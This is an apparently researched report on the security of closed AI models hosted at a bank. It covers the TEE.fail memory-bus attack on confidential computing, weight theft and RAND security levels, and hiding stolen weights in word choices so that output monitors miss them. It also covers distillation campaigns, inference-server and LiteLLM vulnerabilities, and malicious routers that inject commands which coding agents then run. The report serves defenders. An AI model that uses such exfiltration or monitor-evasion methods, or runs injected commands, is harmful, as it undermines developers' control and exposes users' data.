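1. They attached the interposer to one memory module and changed the host's operating system so that the data they wanted passed through it.
2. They made Intel's protected signing software produce a signature. During this calculation, the software repeatedly looks up values in a small table, and its choices depend on a secret random number, k.
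3. They built a dictionary of the encrypted table entries and matched the lookups to it. If the table has 16 entries, for example, each lookup reveals four bits, so 64 lookups reveal a 256-bit number.
4. They used k to calculate the private key.

The last step is simple algebra. In this kind of signature, h is the hash of the message, d is the private key, and r and s are the two published parts of the signature. They are related by

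s = (h + r × d) / k

so anyone who learns k can calculate

d = (s × k − h) / r

Here the calculations, including division, are modulo a fixed large number. One signature was enough to obtain the key.

The stolen key certifies a processor's attestation keys. With it, Chuang and colleagues could sign a report for any software on any machine, even one with no protection, and verifiers would treat it as coming from a genuine, fully updated Intel processor. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says the attack took about 15 minutes and that a forged report with nonsensical measurements still received Intel's highest trust rating.

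The researchers also defeated GPU attestation, without stealing a key from the GPU. They presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. The report showed that a protected GPU existed somewhere, but because the Intel report was forged, there was no reliable evidence of where. Two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without protection.

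The method also worked on a server with AMD's recent Zen 5 processors, where Chuang and colleagues took signing keys from encryption software inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from a malicious hypervisor, but it does not hide the signals on the physical connection.

Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, also used interposers. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), they affected third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory and targeted SGX, Intel's technology for protecting part of a program. TEE.fail extended WireTap's method to newer DDR5 memory and to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors.

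### Whether physical attacks are out of scope

Intel says TEE.fail does not change its position that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it plans no mitigation. The chipmakers expect data center operators to keep attackers away from the hardware.

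That is a reasonable division of work for many cloud customers. Neither a criminal on the internet nor a cloud administrator working remotely can install an interposer. An attacker inside the data center would also have to control the host's software and avoid guards and cameras. But even if attestation protects the bank from the cloud company's ordinary administrators, the bank still has to trust the company's physical security. Lugani and Haridas's claim that the operator is outside the trust boundary holds for access through software, but TEE.fail shows that it does not hold for someone who can open the server.

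The chipmakers' argument is much weaker when the bank holds the machine, because the developer is then using confidential computing to protect the weights from the bank, which is also responsible for guarding the server. VentureBeat's article says that even physical possession of Cirrascale's server does not give access to the model, but the chipmakers do not promise this for attacks on the memory connection.

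Google's certified server has a vulnerable type of processor, the fifth-generation Xeon 8592+, and uses DDR5 memory. Chuang and colleagues do not include this server among the targets they describe, so it is not known whether its other defenses would stop the attack.

Suppose a dishonest technician at the bank started the server with a modified operating system and stole its Intel key. The technician could then forge a report for an unprotected virtual machine. If Google accepted the report and released the key for the weights, the technician could decrypt the model. This would be easier than reading the weights from memory, because the dictionary method works on data with few possible values, such as the entries in a small table.

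Google manages the software on its appliance, which should make the first step harder. Google could also refuse reports from processors it does not recognize. Chuang and colleagues recommend approving individual processors and confirming that they are in a secure location, and some blockchain services have begun to do this. These measures work well in a guarded cloud data center but help less here, because the technician is attacking an approved processor in the approved building.

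Tamper detection might work better. Cirrascale's chief executive says any violation of the protection shuts the server down and leaves a marker, after which the machine has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. A sensor on the case could detect someone opening it to install an interposer. But an interposer that only reads data need not change any of it, so encryption alone may not reveal it. VentureBeat reports no independent test of the mechanism.

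Intel told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption through microcode, so updates cannot remove the underlying weakness from existing processors. Future processors could encrypt repeated values differently each time, as Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers did, but Intel had dropped that feature so it could protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB.

A bank that hosts a closed model on its premises can reduce the risk by locking the server in a separate cabinet, requiring two people to be present whenever someone opens it, and keeping camera recordings. This attack is less of a threat to the bank's loan files on its own server than on a rented one, because the bank controls who can enter the room. The main risk is to the developer's weights, so the agreement should settle who may inspect the hardware and who pays if the weights leak.

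## Theft of weights and copying through the API

The developer's weights are stored on the server in the bank's data center, at cloud companies and in the developer's own data centers, and a thief needs only one of these copies. An outsider can also learn from a closed model without a copy, by sending it prompts and keeping the answers.

### What a thief gains

Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only computers and the model's architecture, or structure. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to infer it from them.

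A thief can use the model or sell access to it without paying the developer, and the developer cannot see the prompts or cut off access. The stolen copy lacks the filters that the developer runs around its model, and the thief can try to train away the refusals built into the weights. The thief can also study the model for weaknesses. Someone with the weights of the model that summarizes the bank's loan applications could test thousands of wordings in private, then submit an application with the one that most reliably hides a debt.

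Developers cannot recall stolen weights. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two. It cites reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

### Why more hosts mean more risk

Each additional cloud, region or customer site needs its own copy of the weights, and each brings its own administrators and suppliers. If every copy had a 1% chance of theft in a year, and the chances were independent, the chance of losing at least one of n copies would be

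1 − 0.99^n

or about 10% for ten copies and 26% for 30. The 1% is only an illustration, and real risks are not independent, because a flaw in shared software could expose every copy at once.

RAND lists extra, less secure copies of the weights and suppliers with access to them as separate routes an attacker could use. Some experts it interviewed said the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Software that lets employees run a model but not copy its files would ease this conflict.

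*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorized group used access that Anthropic had given a contractor to reach Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most restricted models, on the day its limited release began. Reaching a model is less serious than copying it, because the developer can cut off access once it notices, but the contractor's access was enough to get around the limits on who could use the model.

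### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report introduced the security levels that people now use to discuss weight theft. It lists 38 attack routes in nine categories, including software flaws, stolen passwords, bribery and armed break-ins. Experts from AI companies, government and the security industry helped estimate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker. RAND then defined a security level (SL) for each class and listed the measures a system would need to stop attackers of that class.

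| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that makes copying weights difficult | Two |
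| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing | Four |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights | Eight |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Spending more in one area cannot make up for a gap in another, since a better firewall does not stop a bribed employee from carrying out a disk.

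RAND says the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to the know-how behind a model and lists 44 attack routes. Know-how is harder to guard than weights because an employee can reveal a training method in a short conversation.

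### What developers say about their own security

In a 2025 report on level 3 of its AI Safety Levels (ASL-3), Anthropic said its measures protected model weights against non-state attackers. These measures included limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve certain actions.

In May 2025 Anthropic amended its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working under a state's influence, from the ASL-3 promise. Previously it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". RAND's SL3 is meant to cover insider threats, so a buyer should not treat ASL-3 and SL3 as equivalent.

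The change led to an argument about cloud partners. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questioned whether Anthropic's weights were safe from a cloud company whose executives supported a theft. A reply on Anthropic's behalf said its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), did not cover this threat and doubted that executives would approve such a plan. The post's author disagreed about what the policy covered. Either way, an Anthropic statement that it meets ASL-3 does not promise protection against a cloud company's leadership.

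Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in February 2026. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy recommends RAND's SL4 to the industry, along with protection against insiders, including the chief executive. This recommendation does not mean that Anthropic has reached SL4.

The policy also provides for regular Risk Reports and outside reviews of them, although thezvi notes that Anthropic promises only to "work towards a practice of" comprehensive public review. The first report covers weight security in an appendix of about two pages. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that concern about AI-assisted hacking influenced the later report's appendix on weight security, even though the policy has no formal rating for that risk.

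Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some details, partly to avoid helping attackers. Employees, the board and a trust that helps oversee the company receive the full version. That reason for secrecy is sensible, but it means the bank has to rely on reviewers who have seen more than the public has.

In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said it offered its best models through an API so that the weights would "remain controlled", and named Microsoft as its technology partner. The article came out around the time of RAND's original research. The number of hosts has since grown, and AWS and Google Cloud now also offer OpenAI's closed models. Google uses confidential virtual machines for Gemini, but this measure alone does not establish the company's security level.

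RAND wrote in 2026 that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at its lower levels of protection for know-how. That wording is too cautious to show what any one company does. The bank's best option is to ask each developer which attackers its protection covers, whether that protection extends to every cloud partner, and who tested it.

### Plans for the highest level

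Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), members of the SL5 Task Force, published a first draft of the requirements for SL5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The task force is a nonprofit project whose acknowledged contributors include security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a US national program with the same goal.

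The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It places the weights in "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single building and on a network with no outside connections. Only approved and signed code can run there. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and staff must move anything larger on encrypted drives.

Some of the necessary technology does not exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the processor's protected environment to isolate their memory, and do not know whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government help.

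Even if the plan succeeds, it may not protect the model the bank uses. The draft is mainly for a developer whose models carry out AI research inside the company. The network it describes has no public connections, so a model that answers the bank's requests over the internet would have to run somewhere else.

### Limits on outgoing data

The size of a large model can help protect it from theft when the hardware limits how much data can leave. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 TB. At 1 Gbit/s, a thief could send it out in about 2.2 hours. If the hardware allowed only 1 GB to leave each day, the theft would take 1,000 days, or almost three years. By then the model would probably be out of date, and the developer would have had much longer to notice the theft.

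Anthropic uses limits of this kind. AI for Less Suffering quotes the company's explanation that they "leverage model weight size to create a security advantage". Such a limit works even if nobody detects the intruder, as long as the intruder cannot change it, which is why RAND's SL4 calls for hardware limits.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 KB, so a limit of 1 GB a day would be enough for about 33,000 users. But a service with 100 million users would send out about 3 TB a day, three times the size of the model.

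Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limits assume the weights are much larger than the outputs the system has to send out. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. The case for a strict limit is strong for an isolated research network, but a popular API needs other protections too.

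A network limit also doesn't stop someone from copying 1 TB onto a portable drive, which is a particular concern for a closed model on the bank's premises.

### How compression changes the calculation

Brown and colleagues studied a thief who already controls the server and hides data in answers sent to accounts that the thief also controls. They estimate the number of days, T, as

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

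Here M is the model's size in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each account receives a day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data.

The table applies their formula to a 3.6 TB model, with 200,000 accounts and 10% of the output available for hidden data.

| What each account receives daily | No compression | Compressed to 1/32 |
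|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of audio | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |

If the developer has a 0.1% chance of detecting the thief each day, a theft that takes T days has a 0.999^T chance of success. For the text-only service, compression raises that chance from about 0.2% to 83%. These assumptions favor the thief, because a developer might well notice 200,000 coordinated accounts, and the formula does not raise the chance of detection when the thief sends more data.

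A thief can compress a model much more than a normal user would, because the stolen model does not have to work immediately. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, then repaired it with a little extra training. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. They call this 16-fold compression, although the reduction from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

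A larger model, with 7 billion parameters and less repair training, did worse, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter. The paper's claim that compression could reach 100-fold or more rests mainly on how closely a 70-billion-parameter model's compressed weights matched the originals. The researchers did not test whether the compressed model still gave useful answers.

The more modest result would still weaken the 1 GB limit. At 1.15 bits per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters takes up about 144 GB, so stealing it would take 144 days instead of 1,000. A developer should therefore base its limit on the smallest useful copy of a model rather than the size of the file it serves.

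Making weights harder to compress raised the thief's cost by only 3% to 10%. Brown and colleagues preferred a hidden watermark that records where and when the developer made a copy. This can help trace a theft but does not prevent one. The watermark survived further training, but they did not test it against a thief trying to remove it.

### Checking answers for hidden data

A thief who controls the server can hide data by choosing between words that fit equally well, such as "big" for 0 and "large" for 1. A filter that looks for strange text would miss this. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose checking whether the model would really have chosen those words:

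1. The server generates an answer using random numbers that come from a known starting value, the seed.
2. A separate, trusted server receives the same prompt and seed and works out which word the model should have chosen at each point.
3. The trusted server compares the two answers and flags words that the model was unlikely to have chosen.

Even without tampering, answers from the same model do not always match, because computers can round numbers differently. A careful thief can hide data in these small differences. On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the information in the output. They estimate that this would lengthen the theft of a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200 days on a busy service.

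If the thief also compressed the model to 144 GB, the 200 days would shrink to about 29. The developer would still have much more time to respond, but the model would not lose its value in that time.

One of the researchers, who works at Anthropic, also contributed to a follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026). Its method combines weak evidence from many answers. It quickly caught thieves who did not know the seed, but missed some slow leaks by a thief who did. It can also miss small secrets, such as a 32-byte encryption key, which is about 30 billion times smaller than a 1 TB model. A thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights might need only that key.

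### Recovering parameters through an API

An outsider can sometimes calculate part of a model from its answers without breaking into a server. Brown and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Tramèr and colleagues that recovered the exact weights of a simple classifier through an API. Such a classifier returns a probability p, which depends on the input x, the weights w and a constant b:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + b

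Each answer gives the attacker one linear equation, so n + 1 well-chosen questions are enough to find all n of the classifier's weights and the constant.

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered the exact final layer of a large language model through its API. This layer turns the model's internal result into a score for each possible token. The attack did not reveal the other layers, so the attacker could not run the model. RAND's SL3 includes a limit on requests from the same credentials. This makes attacks that need many requests harder, though an attacker could spread the requests over several accounts.

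### Distillation campaigns

Distillation means training a new model on the answers of another. Developers use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models, but most forbid competitors from distilling them. A distiller never obtains the original weights, so limits meant to stop the theft of terabytes of data do not prevent distillation. Rinberg and colleagues' check would not prevent it either, because the answers are genuine.

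Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which helps explain why checking them one at a time might reveal little.

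The prompts focused on coding, reasoning and tool use. In some of them, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produced material for training DeepSeek's own models to reason. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers. The resellers ran networks of accounts on Anthropic's API and on other companies' clouds, replaced accounts that Anthropic closed, and mixed the distillers' prompts with those of ordinary customers. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once.

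Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers. But it did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot repeat the attribution. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and used the case to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China.

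How much the companies gained is less certain than how many exchanges they collected. Anthropic says that rapid progress at such labs depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it gives no measurements. A convincing test would compare a model trained with Claude's answers to the same model trained without them. Brown and colleagues note that models distilled through an API usually perform significantly worse than the original. But a distiller may want to improve only a few skills, and 13 million targeted answers could help with that.

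Anthropic has responded with software that looks for coordinated accounts, stricter checks on the account types that distillers misuse most often, and changes meant to make answers less useful for training. It also shares warning signs with cloud companies and other developers. This cooperation is especially important on services such as Bedrock, where the developer depends on the cloud company to notice a campaign.

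HiddenLayer's *NSPM-11 Elevates AI Security from Best Practice to National Security Requirement* reports that a US national security memorandum also names distillation as a threat. Stricter detection of distillation could inconvenience legitimate customers. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of similar prompts on a narrow subject, and a bank that summarizes 100,000 loan applications with the same instructions produces much the same pattern. The bank should use one verified account, tell the provider how much traffic to expect, and have another model ready in case an automated system suspends its access.

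## Serving software, gateways and credentials

A bank that wants a backup model in case a provider suspends its account often puts a gateway between its applications and the models. The gateway accepts requests in one format and forwards them to whichever provider or server the bank has chosen. LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, also manages keys and tracks costs. This is convenient, but one program then holds the keys to all of the bank's model accounts.

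### The path of one request

Suppose the loan system needs a summary of an application.

1. The loan system sends the text to the gateway, along with a key that the gateway issued to it. The connection is encrypted, but the encryption ends at the gateway, which holds the text in readable form.
2. The gateway checks the key, chooses a model and attaches the bank's own key for that provider. It keeps the provider keys in a configuration file, a database or environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts.
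3. The gateway opens a second encrypted connection to an outside provider or to the bank's own inference server, the software that loads a model and answers requests. That machine decrypts the text and keeps it in memory while the model works.
4. The answer returns through the gateway, which records the cost and may also store the prompt and answer in a log.
5. The loan system receives the summary and may log it too.

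The loan application is therefore readable in three places, and each may keep a copy in its logs. Of the three, only the gateway should hold the provider keys.

### Flaws in inference servers

According to *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026), makers of serving software often assume it will run on a trusted network, and they leave users to isolate it. This helps explain why the same kinds of flaw keep appearing.

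Serving software can be attacked through the data its processes exchange. A large model may run as several processes that send each other data, and some servers have packed that data in the unsafe pickle format. vLLM, a widely used inference server, did this in its optional connection to Mooncake, a system for sharing cached results between machines. The flaw, CVE-2025-32444, let anyone who could reach the connection run commands on the server. vLLM 0.8.5 fixed it. A bank that accepted only safetensors models could still have been vulnerable, because the pickle data arrived over the network, not in a model file.

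Memory errors can occur when a server reads a model file that gives false information about its own contents. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) describes such a flaw in Ollama, a program for running models locally. The flaw, CVE-2026-7482, works as follows:

1. The attacker uploads a GGUF file whose header claims that a tensor is much larger than the data in the file.
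2. The attacker asks Ollama to create a quantized model from it. Ollama reads past the end of the data and copies whatever is next in its memory into the new model.
3. The attacker has Ollama upload the new model to a server the attacker controls, then extracts the copied memory.

That memory may contain API keys, system prompts and other users' conversations. The attacker needs no password, and the uploaded file doesn't have to contain malicious code that a scanner could detect. Ollama 0.17.1 fixed the flaw.

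Some memory flaws only stop the service. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) reports one that let outsiders use up a vLLM server's memory through its support for Nemotron-VL, a model that reads images. At the bank, such an attack would stop loan summaries until someone restarted the server.

Attackers can also escape from a container to the machine that runs it. Containers on one machine share its operating system, and NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives them access to the GPU. In 2025 researchers at the security company Wiz found that a malicious container could make the toolkit run code with full rights on the host. If several customers shared the machine, the attacker could then reach the others' models and data. NVIDIA fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit. Giving each customer a separate virtual machine would keep this attack from reaching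 other customers.

### Servers that anyone can use

*Ollama in the Wild* (2026) notes that the API of the Ollama model server has no built-in authentication. Anyone who can reach it can send prompts and add, copy or delete models. An outsider could therefore delete the bank's loan model and install another under the same name.

The security research group SentinelLABS worked with Censys, a company that scans the internet, to count publicly exposed Ollama servers. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. According to TechRadar's *Over 175,000 publicly exposed Ollama AI servers discovered worldwide*, all of them were usable without a password, and about half let the model call tools, for example to run code or contact other systems.

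The share of servers without a password is weak evidence of how careful Ollama's users are in general. An owner who wants a password has to put another program in front of Ollama, and a scan may not recognize a server protected this way. The total may also be higher than the number online at any one time, since many of the servers were on home connections, whose addresses can change. Some of the servers may be decoys set up by researchers.

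Hammouchi and Lenzini cite a broader scan of 320,102 public services running 15 kinds of serving software, which found that passwords and encryption were both widely missing. The Ollama memory flaw probably affected more than 300,000 servers worldwide, according to The Hacker News.

TechRadar blames users for the exposed servers, because Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on unless someone changes the setting. Hammouchi and Lenzini place more of the blame on the software's design. Ollama's instructions for sharing a server among several users include accepting connections on every network interface, so a user who follows them without a firewall ends up with a public server.

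Attackers find such servers quickly. Hammouchi and Lenzini set up a decoy that imitated Ollama, vLLM, LiteLLM and other services, and the first probes arrived within hours. Over eight weeks in 2026, the decoy received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. Most addresses sent only one request, and many belonged to known scanning services, so these figures mainly show how quickly a new server is found.

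### Attacks on gateways

A gateway is a more valuable target than a single inference server because of the keys it holds. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting CVE-2026-42271, a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) explains that LiteLLM had two functions for testing a connection to an outside tool before saving it. Both accepted a command in the request and ran it on the gateway's machine.

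LiteLLM required a valid gateway key to use its test functions but did not check what the key's owner was allowed to do. An employee with permission only to request summaries could have taken over the gateway. Researchers at Horizon3.ai then showed that an attacker could take it over without a key by exploiting BadHost, a flaw in Starlette, a web library that LiteLLM depends on. LiteLLM 1.83.7 limits the test functions to administrators and updates Starlette.

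Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy recorded attempts to misuse the same two functions. Three sources sent it 601 requests, each containing a program that would search the machine for credentials. The program looked for about 80 named settings, starting in LiteLLM's own processes, then tried to obtain the machine's cloud credentials and use them to open the owner's secret stores. A second version appeared three days later and could also search Microsoft's cloud.

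The program would have sent its findings back in the response to the attacker's own request, disguised as a tool description. A firewall that looks for unusual outgoing connections would miss this, because the server appears only to be answering a request. The decoy ran none of the code, and three sources are too few to estimate how common the attack is. Wiz's decoys also recorded attacks on LiteLLM, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

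### The LiteLLM compromises of 2026

Attackers also put malicious code into LiteLLM itself, twice in 2026. The first case began with Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua. After an earlier breach, Aqua replaced its credentials over several days instead of all at once. The company believes the attacker may have used an old credential that was still valid to steal the new ones, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). The criminal group TeamPCP then compromised Trivy on March 19.

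LiteLLM used Trivy to check its software. On March 24 the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the main public site for Python packages. LiteLLM believes the compromise came through Trivy (*Security Update*, 2026). The malicious versions collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, which looked like a LiteLLM address but was not.

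PyPI blocked the packages after about 40 minutes. A researcher at the company FutureSearch had reported the malware after it disrupted his computer. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that hundreds of bots then flooded the public discussion of the problem, and that someone using the project owner's account closed the discussion.

Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made container, were not affected because the image specified exact versions of its packages. Anyone who installed LiteLLM during those 40 minutes without specifying a version could have received the malware. So could users of other software that installs LiteLLM automatically, even if they had never heard of LiteLLM.

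Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to AI companies, was the first organization to confirm that it was a victim. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) says the malware gave an intruder access to some of its systems from March 24 to 30, and that the intruder downloaded personal information. The malware had been available on PyPI for only forty minutes. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) reported that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about 4 TB, but Mercor's notice does not confirm that amount.

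The number of victims is uncertain. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) estimates that the malicious versions may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organizations. The number that lost data may be smaller.

After the March attack, LiteLLM built a new release system with stricter checks and began signing its Docker images. On October 21, that system published another malicious version, 1.107.0, this time as a Docker image as well as on PyPI. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that someone had placed in a public code repository in May. The attackers used the key to get three access tokens for GitHub, which hosts LiteLLM's code. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they used stolen tokens to both submit and approve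 the malicious packages.

The new malware stole cloud credentials and AI provider keys, according to Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026). Using the official image had protected customers in March but did not in October. The new signatures may not have helped either if the compromised release system also signed the malicious image.

### Routers run by strangers

Some firms and many individual programmers use a gateway run by someone else, usually called a router or relay. These services may offer lower prices or access to models unavailable in the user's country. Like the bank's own gateway, the router decrypts each request before passing it on, so its operator can read and change everything that passes through it.

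*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou et al., 2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free routers. One paid router and eight free ones added malicious code to the answers. Two routers did so only under certain conditions, which makes the behavior harder to catch in a short test. The researchers also planted Amazon cloud credentials in their requests and monitored their use. Seventeen routers used these credentials, and another used a planted private key to take cryptocurrency. Other routers may have recorded secrets without using them, which this method cannot detect.

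A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers from 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. The two results are compatible. If 2.1% of all relays were malicious, as in the first study, a random sample of 20 would contain no malicious relays about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues also excluded relays that accept only cryptocurrency, and their requests contained no secrets worth stealing.

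The researchers also found that four relays returned tool calls even though the requests had disabled tools, but none did so in a repeat test. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for the same request. For one short question, the official API counted 36 tokens and two relays reported 4,416. These relays may have added hidden instructions to the prompt or counted tokens differently. At least one relay charged for the extra tokens.

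Changed answers are especially dangerous for agents because they act on what they receive. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, write an answer as

r = (text, action)

where the text is the explanation a person reads and the action is the command the agent will run. In one of their four attacks, the router leaves the text alone and adds a command to the action. In another, it also rewrites the text to justify the new command. They tried 400 malicious changes on four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, and without extra protection the agents resisted none of them. A list of permitted commands and a review by a second model each reduced the risk but did not remove it.

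These checks run after the router has changed the answer, so they have no original to compare it with. A signature from the model's provider would reveal the change, but Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, reports that no major provider signs tool calls. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running the router inside attested hardware. This design blocked all four attacks in the paper's tests, but the router's operator has to adopt it. A bank can avoid the problem by running its own gateway or connecting directly to the provider.

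### Stolen keys and their resale

Anyone who has an API key can use it, and the owner is billed. In another experiment, Liu, Shou and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, which strangers used to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4. The researchers also set up poorly protected decoy services, which handled 2 billion billed tokens. The traffic included 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and contained 99 credentials. In 401 sessions, the agent was set to act without asking for approval.

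Even an honestly run router can expose its customers if it forwards their requests through a stolen key or an unsafe server, and the customers would see only a working model at a low price.

Criminals also run models on other people's servers, which is called LLMjacking. They use exposed Ollama servers to generate spam or malware, or sell access to the servers. The owner of a stolen API key may notice a sudden rise in spending. The bank may get no separate bill for the use of its own server, so it has to watch for unexplained GPU use.

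Agents create another way for keys to leak, because a key in the prompt may end up in an answer, a log or a router's records. A safer design keeps the key in a separate vault and lets trusted software attach it to a request after the agent has decided what to do. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) estimates how much a vault helps by multiplying scores for likelihood and impact. The risk from secrets pasted into prompts falls from 25 to 4, but the risk from connections with too many permissions falls only from 20 to 15. These scores are judgments, not measured rates, but a vault's protection is limited because an attacker who controls the agent can misuse a connection without seeing the key.

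### Isolation between customers

Services that run models for many customers have to keep those customers isolated from one another, even when one customer's model is malicious. In 2024 researchers at Wiz uploaded a model with a harmful pickle file to Hugging Face's hosted inference service, which ran it. From inside the container, the researchers contacted the internal address where a cloud machine can get its own credentials. They used those credentials to gain wider access to the cluster, which could have exposed other customers' models.

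Hugging Face fixed the flaws, and Wiz recommended that such services stop containers from reaching the credential address. Wiz found a related weakness at Replicate, another hosting company, where a malicious model could have read or changed other customers' requests in a shared queue. Replicate fixed this after Wiz reported it.

The problem continued in 2026, when the program that Hammouchi and Lenzini captured tried the same kind of internal address and the July break-in at Hugging Face also spread through stolen credentials. A bank that uses a shared platform should ask whether each customer's model runs in its own virtual machine and which credentials that machine can obtain.

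### Matching controls to failures

Each control in the table would have helped in at least one of these cases, but each also leaves a gap.

| Control | Where it helps | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials | A leaked key, such as LiteLLM's master key, may expire before anyone misuses it | Use of the key soon after the theft |
| Least privilege | An ordinary gateway key cannot run administrative functions | Flaws such as BadHost that bypass the check |
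| Limits on outgoing connections | The March malware could not have reached its collection address | Secrets returned inside an answer |
| Separate accounts and keys for each application | A thief can use only one application's budget and data | Theft from a gateway that holds all the keys |
| Loading models in a process without secrets | The Ollama memory flaw would reveal no provider keys | Exposure of prompts in memory |
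| Exact package versions, updated after a delay | The bank would not have installed LiteLLM's malicious versions automatically | Known flaws in the old version until the bank updates |

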